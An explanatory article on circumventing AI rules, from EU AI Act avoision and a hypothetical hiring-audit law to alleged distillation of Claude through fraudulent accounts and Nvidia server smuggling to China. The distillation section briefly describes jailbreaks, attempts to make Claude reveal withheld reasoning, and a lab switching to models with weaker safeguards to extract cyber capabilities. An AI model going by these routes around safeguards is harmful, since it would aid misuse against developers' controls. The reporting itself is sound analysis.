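# How people and organisations circumvent the rules that govern AI

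## What counts as circumventing AI rules

People or organisations circumvent an AI rule when they defeat its purpose, whether or not they break it. Both public authorities and companies set these rules. National governments restrict the sale of advanced chips, the European Union imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk, and some cities set conditions for particular uses, such as hiring or policing. The companies that build the largest models publish safety commitments and decide who may use their products. Circumvention ranges from ordinary legal planning to crime.

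Most of the rules work through procedures, because officials cannot see from outside what a buyer will do with a chip or how a model behaves. These procedures require the regulated party to hand over information or submit to a check, so they depend at some point on that party's honesty or competence.

| Procedure | How it works | What it needs from the regulated party |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A government must approve a sale before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses | A true description of the item and of the end user, meaning the person or body that finally uses it |
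| Pre-release government access | Officials test a model before the public can use it | The same model that the developer means to release, early enough for the tests to matter |
| Audit | An auditor checks a system or a company against a standard | Complete records, and a system that behaves during the audit as it does at work |
| Incident report | An operator tells a regulator about a crash or other harm | Staff who notice the event, and a full account of it |
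| Registration | A firm enters itself or its system in an official register | A firm that recognises that the rule covers it |
| Published safety framework | A developer sets out in public how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models | Conduct that matches the document, and an admission when it does not |

Registration is perhaps the most vulnerable of these because it often relies on self-classification, where the regulated party decides which legal category applies to it and therefore which duties it has. A firm that wrongly decides it has no duties never appears in the register, and an official reading the register cannot tell that it is missing.

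### Evasion, avoidance, avoision and non-compliance

Tax lawyers have long distinguished evasion from avoidance, and the distinction is useful for AI rules too. Evasion is circumvention that breaks the law, usually through concealment or false statements. Avoidance is lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule applies less or not at all. Avoision, which lies between them, follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Non-compliance is a failure to do what a rule requires, whether from intent, neglect or ignorance, so it includes all evasion and much else.

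*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term "avoision", which legal scholars had already used for copyright and labour law, to the EU's AI Act. It sorts the possible manoeuvres into three tiers, and includes a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by cutting the cost of compliance. One precedent it cites is that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get crops with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified".

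A hypothetical law helps show what counts as circumvention. Suppose a city requires every employer that scores job applicants with software to commission a yearly bias audit, which tests whether the tool selects or scores members of different groups at different rates. A courier company uses such a tool but tells the city that it has none. An insurer has its tool rebuilt so that it no longer scores applicants and only recommends them to a recruiter, who clicks to accept. The insurer's lawyers conclude that the law no longer covers the tool. A bakery bought the original scoring tool from a vendor and has never heard of the law.

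The courier company is evading the rule because the duty applied to it and its statement was false. The bakery is only non-compliant. Its applicants are no better protected than the courier company's, but a letter from the city may be enough to get the bakery to comply. If it received the letter and then hid the tool, it would be evading the rule too.

Whether the insurer's redesign is avoidance, avoision or evasion depends on what its recruiters do and what it tells the city. If recruiters read each application and often overrule the software, a person makes the decision, the danger the city had in mind has shrunk, and the redesign is avoidance. If they accept every recommendation within seconds, it is avoision, because applicants face the same tool with the same possible bias and no audit. If the city asks and the insurer answers that its recruiters study every file, when its own logs show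 otherwise, that is evasion, even though the software hasn't changed. Yew and colleagues expect a similar move under the EU Act, which they call adding human "veneers" to a system, and warn that it may not reduce the risk because people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

The border between avoision and evasion thus usually depends on facts, above all on what a firm said and whether it was true. The border between avoidance and avoision is harder to settle because it depends on what a law is for, and laws often have more than one aim. Yew and colleagues read the AI Act as meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and also to promote innovation, so a firm that scales back its product to escape a duty can claim to serve the second aim. Lawmakers also leave gaps on purpose. If the invented city had exempted recommendations after employers asked it to, the insurer would be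 doing what lawmakers meant to allow. Calling conduct avoision therefore requires an argument about the law's purpose.

Some ways of avoiding a rule are not circumvention. An employer that stops using hiring software and interviews every applicant avoids the audit, but it also exposes no applicant to a biased tool.

### Circumvention and attacks on models

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It targets the model's behaviour, whereas circumvention targets a procedure that people run, such as a licence application or an identity check. Someone with a valid account and all the required documents can jailbreak a model, and an exporter can lie on a form without using a model. Engineers can respond to a jailbreak with retraining or filters, while responding to a false form requires inspectors, better verification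 or a change in the law.

Real conduct can combine the two, as in a dispute that ran through 2026. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. It alleges that Chinese laboratories gained access anyway to carry out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to laboratories distilling its models covertly, at scale and without permission.

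The laboratories allegedly reached Claude through resellers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), commercial proxy services resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added that these services, also known as "transfer stations", open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use credentials stolen from legitimate customers.

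In February Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three laboratories. The September figures are larger and cover seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not among those accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
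| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not among those accused | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not among those accused | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not among those accused | no count |

The rows cover periods too different for a ranking. An earlier figure for Alibaba is much lower for the same reason, as it covers April to June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts.

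The distinction between circumvention and attack is fairly clear in these campaigns, and either can happen without the other. Using a false account to reach Claude is circumvention because it defeats a rule about who may use the model. Trying to make Claude disclose reasoning that Anthropic deliberately withholds from users is an attack on the model, and the company says several of the laboratories did this too.

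Two of the allegations are hard to categorise for another reason. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which it could do without an account. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax, a kind of concealment also used in chip smuggling.

It is less clear whether any of this is evasion. The bar on Chinese users is a company's rule, and breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime. Paying with stolen cards is a crime, but Anthropic attributes the stolen cards to the proxy services, and how much the laboratories knew would matter to a court. On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, and they too wrote of violated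 terms of use. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware.

Anthropic made the attributions in the table itself and says it reached them "with high confidence". For the February ones, it says it matched internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. This evidence amounts to more than suspicion, but Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and has long supported the export controls that it believes distillation undermines.

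The accused laboratories have said little about the accounts. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. They instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

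Moonshot's staff did answer a related charge. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the company had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in fifteen days must be a Guinness record. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item, reports the exchange. 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, reported that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said K3's gains came from original work on its architecture. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, thought that distillation could not explain its performance. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers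 pointed to a lack of evidence.

These are serious answers about where K3's ability came from, but they do not address the accounts. Anthropic's September allegations against Moonshot mainly concern Anthropic's Opus models, and the fifteen-day argument does not apply to those models.

The Chinese government has denied the conduct and defended the technique. In the first official response to the K3 accusation, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, it called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on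 Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. AP's reporters got no immediate response from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

Fortune (2026) described the dispute as one over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The ministry has a point about distillation, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate, but the defence addresses the training method and not the means of access. A laboratory with permission to distil a model would not circumvent any rules by doing so. If the allegations are true, this case counts as circumvention because of the false identities.

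### When breaking a rule pays

Economists who study crime, following work by Gary Becker in the 1960s, begin with an actor who cares only about gain. Such an actor complies with a rule when

pF ≥ b

Here p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, F is the penalty in money, and b is what the actor gains by breaking the rule. The expected penalty is pF.

Suppose the courier company saves $60,000 by hiding its tool, the fine is $500,000, and the city inspects one employer in fifty. The expected penalty is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000, so the company gains by lying. The city could change that by inspecting 12 per cent of employers, raising the fine to $3 million, or making audits so cheap that the lie saves no more than $10,000.

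Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. Penalties run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. If a firm could save €400,000 by breaking the rules and risked a €35 million fine, a little over a 1 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. In practice the chance would often have to be higher, because the Act keeps its highest fines for practices it prohibits outright and a regulator need not impose the maximum. Yew and colleagues conclude from the figures that high costs push firms to escape the requirements, while heavy penalties push them to stay within the letter of the law as they do so. In terms of the condition, avoision keeps most of b and brings pF close to zero, because lawful conduct carries no penalty. A bigger fine would therefore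 raise the expected penalty for the courier company but not for the insurer, which would have even more reason to prefer its redesign to breaking the law.

The dispute over Claude shows that frequent detection is not enough either. A proxy service loses little when it loses an account, so p can be high while pF stays small. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, which raises F. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training and so lowers b. Safeguards inside a model can lower b too. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled its attempts, and turned to an older Claude model and another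 US company's leading model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

The condition omits several factors. It has no term for reputation, which can lead a well-known company to follow a rule that nobody enforces but may not matter to a shell company. It also assumes that the actor made a calculation, which the bakery never did. A fine cannot deter a firm from breaking a law it has not heard of, but publicity and plain guidance might. Uncertainty about the law makes p harder to estimate. A firm that cannot tell whether a definition covers its product has to guess both whether anyone will check and how a court will read the definition, so some firms will comply needlessly and others will take the risk. The condition also treats an organisation as a single actor, but the manager who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left by the time the company pays the fine.

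### Which cases come to light

Nobody can observe p directly, because nobody has a list of the schemes that succeeded. What the public knows about circumvention comes from prosecutions, official inquiries, leaks and companies' own investigations, all of which are more likely to reveal conduct that was large in scale, careless or exposed by an insider. For example, Anthropic detects distillation by looking for huge volumes of requests that are concentrated in a few areas and highly repetitive in structure. A laboratory that sent fewer and more varied requests would be much harder to find. The company also says that the cases in its September report are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

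With ten known schemes, the total could therefore be a dozen or a thousand. A rise in the count is also ambiguous. Anthropic's figures may have grown between February and September because distillation increased, but Anthropic also improved its detection during the year.

Avoision leaves even fewer traces, because it breaks no law for prosecutors to investigate and firms have good reason to describe it as product design. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it under the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote, and relied on precedents from other fields. The recorded cases therefore make circumvention look more criminal, and perhaps clumsier, than it is.

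The cases that do become public differ in legal standing. A charge is a prosecutor's accusation. In the United States a grand jury may have found probable cause for it, but the law still presumes the defendant innocent. A settlement ends a case by agreement. The company that pays may admit the facts, or may admit nothing and pay only to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the terms matter more than the sum. A conviction follows a guilty plea or a verdict that the prosecution proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a higher court can still overturn it. The September advisory on distillation records what three agencies believe. It is not a charge, settlement or conviction, and the companies it names have had no chance to contest it in court.

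## Smuggling Nvidia servers to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run the largest AI models. US prosecutors allege that smugglers have since evaded these restrictions by sending such chips to China through third countries, in two cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars each.

### What the chip rule forbids

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading ones come from Nvidia, a US company. Other firms buy GPUs from Nvidia and build them into servers, the machines that fill data centres. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful chips, or computers containing them, to China. According to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut,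 2026), the stated purpose was to deny China advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and for intelligence and surveillance. Companies still routinely sell older and weaker chips to China.

The licence requirement still applies after a chip is first sold. A company in Malaysia that lawfully buys a server from California needs a US licence to send it on to China or Hong Kong, which the law calls re-export. BIS can grant licences, so the rule is not a flat ban. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, as The Wire China reported. The announcement did not excuse earlier shipments, and the H200 is one of the chips listed in the indictment that prosecutors unsealed three months later.

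Whether a seller needs a licence depends on where the chip will end up and who will use it. The seller cannot observe either, so it asks the buyer, who may have to sign an end-user certificate. If the buyer names a firm in Thailand, the seller has no reason to apply for a licence to export to China. A false certificate therefore keeps the sale from ever reaching a licensing officer. The seller's own compliance staff have the first chance to catch the lie, but they work for a company that profits from the order. Inspectors have the next chance, but they arrive after the goods have left.

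### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive; both are presumed innocent.

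According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China. They allegedly had executives of a company in Southeast Asia order servers from Super Micro as if for the company's own use. The company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, that made it one of Super Micro's fifteen largest customers.

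Super Micro's vetting of its customers should have caught this, but the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly got around it with false records that presented Company-1 as the end user. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the charges, the compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, and Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. On this account, the vetting failed because the compliance staff had to hold out against a co-founder and board member who wanted the sale.

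Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 then allegedly hired a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. This required a re-export licence, and nobody applied for one. US customs officers probably had little chance of noticing, since the servers left the United States in a genuine delivery to Super Micro's own facilities, and the illegal leg began in a country where the United States does not control the border.

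Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China in this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The $2.5 billion that headlines often describe as smuggled is the total value of Company-1's purchases. The Justice Department alleges that the purpose of those purchases was diversion, but it has put a figure on the diverted goods only for those weeks in April and May.

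Super Micro's audits were meant to confirm that Company-1 still had the servers. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummies, which were non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. They staged thousands of dummies over the course of the scheme. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Scannell also reported, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, that Sun allegedly sent photographs and videos of the dummies to an auditor who was away from the site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

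The last check was a post-shipment verification by the Commerce Department in December 2025, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to the indictment, Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer believed it.

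Both inspections were weak because counting boxes and reading serial numbers only confirms that the labels are present, and labels can be moved from one machine to another. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the dummies, but it would have taken more time and technical skill and required an auditor on site.

### The evidence and the defence

Sun's conviction is the most conclusive result so far. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The plea and the camera footage make it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but a jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew.

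On 8 December, prosecutors announced charges against a third man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, a Chinese citizen, allegedly used several companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Singapore-based Megaspeed. Prosecutors say one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

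The new indictment describes another check that worked but was then allegedly bypassed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the department's announcement and AP's reporting, says that Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If the message is genuine and means what prosecutors think it means, Liaw will have difficulty claiming to have been deceived about the end user. Liaw's lawyers have yet to answer it at trial, which will start in March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

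Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has told investors that Super Micro was a victim. The allegations partly support that view, since the dummies and false leases would have been pointless if the compliance department had been part of the scheme.

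The company's history makes the claim harder to accept without an outside check. Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran. In 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned and wrote that it could no longer rely on what management told it. The board then commissioned a review. Gerut reported that it examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get round export controls. Prosecutors now say the scheme was already running in 2024. A review of 11 transactions could easily have missed it, especially if the reviewers relied on the kind of paperwork the defendants allegedly forged.

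Super Micro has since commissioned a second investigation, led by two directors with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. It has also appointed a new chief compliance officer and begun reviewing its trade compliance programme. The compliance officer reports to the general counsel, who reports to Liang, but the findings of both inquiries go directly to the independent directors. These reporting lines matter because the alleged weakness was a senior executive's power over compliance staff.

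### Other prosecutions

Several other cases follow a similar pattern of a front buyer, a third country and false papers.

| Case | Charges made public | Alleged scale | Alleged route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | November 2025 | 400 A100 GPUs exported, two later shipments stopped | United States to Malaysia and Thailand, then China | Four men arrested and charged, November 2025 |
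| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | $160 million in chips, October 2024 to May 2025 | United States to China | A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged others |
| Thailand orders | March 2026 | One order worth $61.8 million, never delivered | United States to Thailand, then China | Three men arrested in March 2026, formal charges still pending that May |
| Greg Lui and EarthMade Computer | October 2026 | More than $300 million in servers, 2023 to 2024 | United States to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Lui indicted and arrested, no verdict |

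The Florida case involved Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say never took part in a property deal. The company's owners allegedly found customers in China and bought the chips inside the United States, partly from a licensed distributor in Alabama whose owner is also a defendant (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). This avoids the export checks for a time, because a sale from one US company to another is not an export. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) treats such sales as a significant loophole. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that wants Congress to limit Chinese firms' access to the chips wherever those firms are.

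On the day Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the government also announced that Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a smuggling ring. The two actions are compatible, since licensing sales lets officials choose the customers, but defence lawyers may well use the change of policy to argue that the smuggling did little harm.

Lui's case is the largest after Super Micro's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced Lui's arrest on 1 October. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Lui's company allegedly submitted documents naming end users and destinations that the rules would have permitted. Between January and October 2024, the company received more than $176 million from two shipping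 companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods rather than pay the seller for them, so a bank might have noticed payments of that size before an export officer did.

Dent (2026) reported in August, in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, that Taiwan had also brought charges. These matter regardless of their size because the accused worked for Nvidia, while the defendants in the US cases were mostly resellers, brokers and staff of a server maker.

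### The order that the seller stopped

The Thailand case is the best evidence that a seller's checks can work. Prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers for China under the names of Thai companies. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the server maker noticed in January 2024 that emails about an order for 232 servers included a Hong Kong company but not the supposed Thai buyer. Employees of the chipmaker, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious, and the server maker put the order on hold and returned the deposit. English allegedly tried again in April with a certificate that named a different Thai company, but that order also failed.

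The three men were careless in their messages. In one, Kelly allegedly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." English had earlier asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, which the defence may cite as a sign of good faith. Prosecutors can point to a later message in which he appeared to admit that he had faked some company documents for the supposed buyers weeks earlier.

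The server maker in this case was probably Super Micro, because CRN matched the model number on the purchase order to one of the company's products. If so, Super Micro's compliance department turned away a $62 million order from three outsiders in January 2024, and that same year began approving orders, allegedly promoted by a co-founder, that grew to $2.5 billion. Its checks could catch clumsy outsiders but were much weaker against someone who knew how they worked and had the standing to argue with the people who ran them.

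The case also suggests how slowly such schemes come to light. BIS received an anonymous tip with screenshots of the emails in early 2024. Border officers did not seize Kelly's phone, which held the group's messages, until February 2026, and the arrests followed in March. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said most such investigations take years. The prosecutions of 2026 therefore mainly concern smuggling from 2023 to 2025, and charges over this year's shipments may not appear until the end of the decade.

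### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of total smuggling in 2025. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because anyone estimating the total has to start from indirect evidence, such as press reports and resellers' claims, and guess how much smuggling that evidence misses.

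The prosecutions allow a rough comparison. The servers in the Thailand order cost about $266,000 each, and Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 each for a batch of 27. A server of this type usually holds eight GPUs, so the price is about $34,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million of diverted servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 15,000 chips. Adding Lui's case and Operation Gatekeeper brings the total to about 28,000. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the total is nearer 86,000. Newer chips cost more, so the real numbers may be lower.

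Those figures cover about three years, and even the higher one is well below the think tank's median for 2024 alone. Either the median is too high or most smuggling has led to no charges. If the allegations are true, the low end of the think tank's range also looks too low. The payments Lui's company received in 2024 would have bought about 5,000 chips, and Company-1 was also placing orders that year.

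These numbers don't measure how much the smuggling helps China. A chip in a data centre with good networking and maintenance contributes more than one that a reseller has stripped from a server, and Chinese companies also have lawful sources of computing power.

### BIS's capacity to check

BIS has to enforce the rule worldwide. According to Gerut, Congress has approved an extra $44 million for it to combat illicit technology exports, including funding for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. An officer in Taiwan could be useful, since Super Micro's servers allegedly passed through there on their way to Company-1. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts, which would double the export control workforce. The requested budget is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

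The extra staff would also have other work, because AI chips are a small part of what BIS controls. The same officers try to keep ordinary electronic components out of Russian missiles. The penalties show that much of the effort has gone into cases that don't involve smuggled AI chips. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. About $347 million of that came from two settlements, with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment and with Cadence Design Systems over chip-design technology.

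Individuals already face severe punishment. The main charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years in prison, and the two others up to five years each. A longer sentence would add little deterrence. The weak term in the deterrence condition pF ≥ b is p, the chance of punishment, which is close to zero for some defendants as long as they stay abroad. Chang is still at large, and Shao is believed to be in China. The gain, b, is large because the controls make the chips scarce in China. "The money is just too good," said Greg Thomas, whose company sells surveillance of grey markets in semiconductors and so benefits if the problem looks serious.

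More staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or better use of its current staff, would raise the chance of catching smugglers. In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended merging BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into one body with shared intelligence. Members of Congress have also proposed rewards for informants and chips that report their location. China's government opposes the controls, and a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said that the United States overstretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls.

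### The dispute over Nvidia's due diligence

After the arrests in the Thailand case, Nvidia told CRN that "our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers had received no GPUs from it. That is a fair account of the case, in which its employees' doubts helped to stop the order, but it is weak evidence about the process in general because Nvidia cannot count the orders that get past it. The 400 A100s in the Florida case and the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly reached China.

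US officials seem less satisfied. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that they had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. FDD noted that Nvidia previously dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted its AI chips. Nvidia now cites the prosecutions as proof that enforcement works.

Part of the disagreement is about how far Nvidia's responsibility extends. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors and data-centre operators, so it may never deal with the person who signs a false certificate. It can refuse to supply specific buyers, and it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The following month, according to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Liaw invited Shao to order another 256 servers. A no-sell list does little to stop a buyer who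 orders through another company. But Nvidia knows more than anyone about where its chips should be, and critics can reasonably ask why it did not look harder at a customer's sudden growth.

Nvidia also argues that smuggling is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. This argument has some merit, since large server clusters are hard to run without the manufacturer's help. But if the Super Micro allegations are true, buyers in China kept ordering for two years, which suggests they found the servers worth buying even without support.

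In the week before the December indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

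## Chips built below the limit, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

Chinese companies also had three ways to get American computing power without smuggling or false papers. They could buy chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall below the export limit, order through subsidiaries outside China while exporters were unsure whether the rules covered such sales, or rent chips that stayed in data centres abroad. BIS took about a year to respond to the redesigned chips and about another year to settle the doubt over subsidiaries. It did not restrict the rentals until November 2026, four years after the first chip controls.

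### Chips designed to fit the limit

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS now calls the measure of computing power total processing performance (TPP). It is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

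The limit on connection speed made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow connections leave the chips idle part of the time. The limit also let Nvidia keep selling its fastest gaming cards, which have plenty of computing power but poor connections. But the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a manufacturer could escape it by reducing either a chip's computing power or its connection speed.

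Within weeks of the US export limit, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that transfers data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a version of the H100 with a lower transfer speed, followed in 2023. Both kept the computing power of the originals.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
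| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | about 2,000 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | about 3,350 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | about 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | about 4,800 | Licence needed, with easier review since January 2026 |

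Nvidia defended the A800 by saying that it met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia deceived nobody by selling it, since BIS had set and published the limits and expected companies to keep selling chips that fell below them.

Whether the redesign was avoidance or avoision depends on how much of the danger the lower speed removed. In the H800's case it seems to have removed little, so avoision is the better description. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, the basis of the reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had to write special software to reduce the traffic between chips and to keep the chips busy while data was in transit, but the limit did not stop them. The rule covered commercial buyers in China too, so it would be a weak defence for Nvidia to say that the rule was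 officially aimed at China's armed forces and intelligence services and that DeepSeek is a commercial laboratory.

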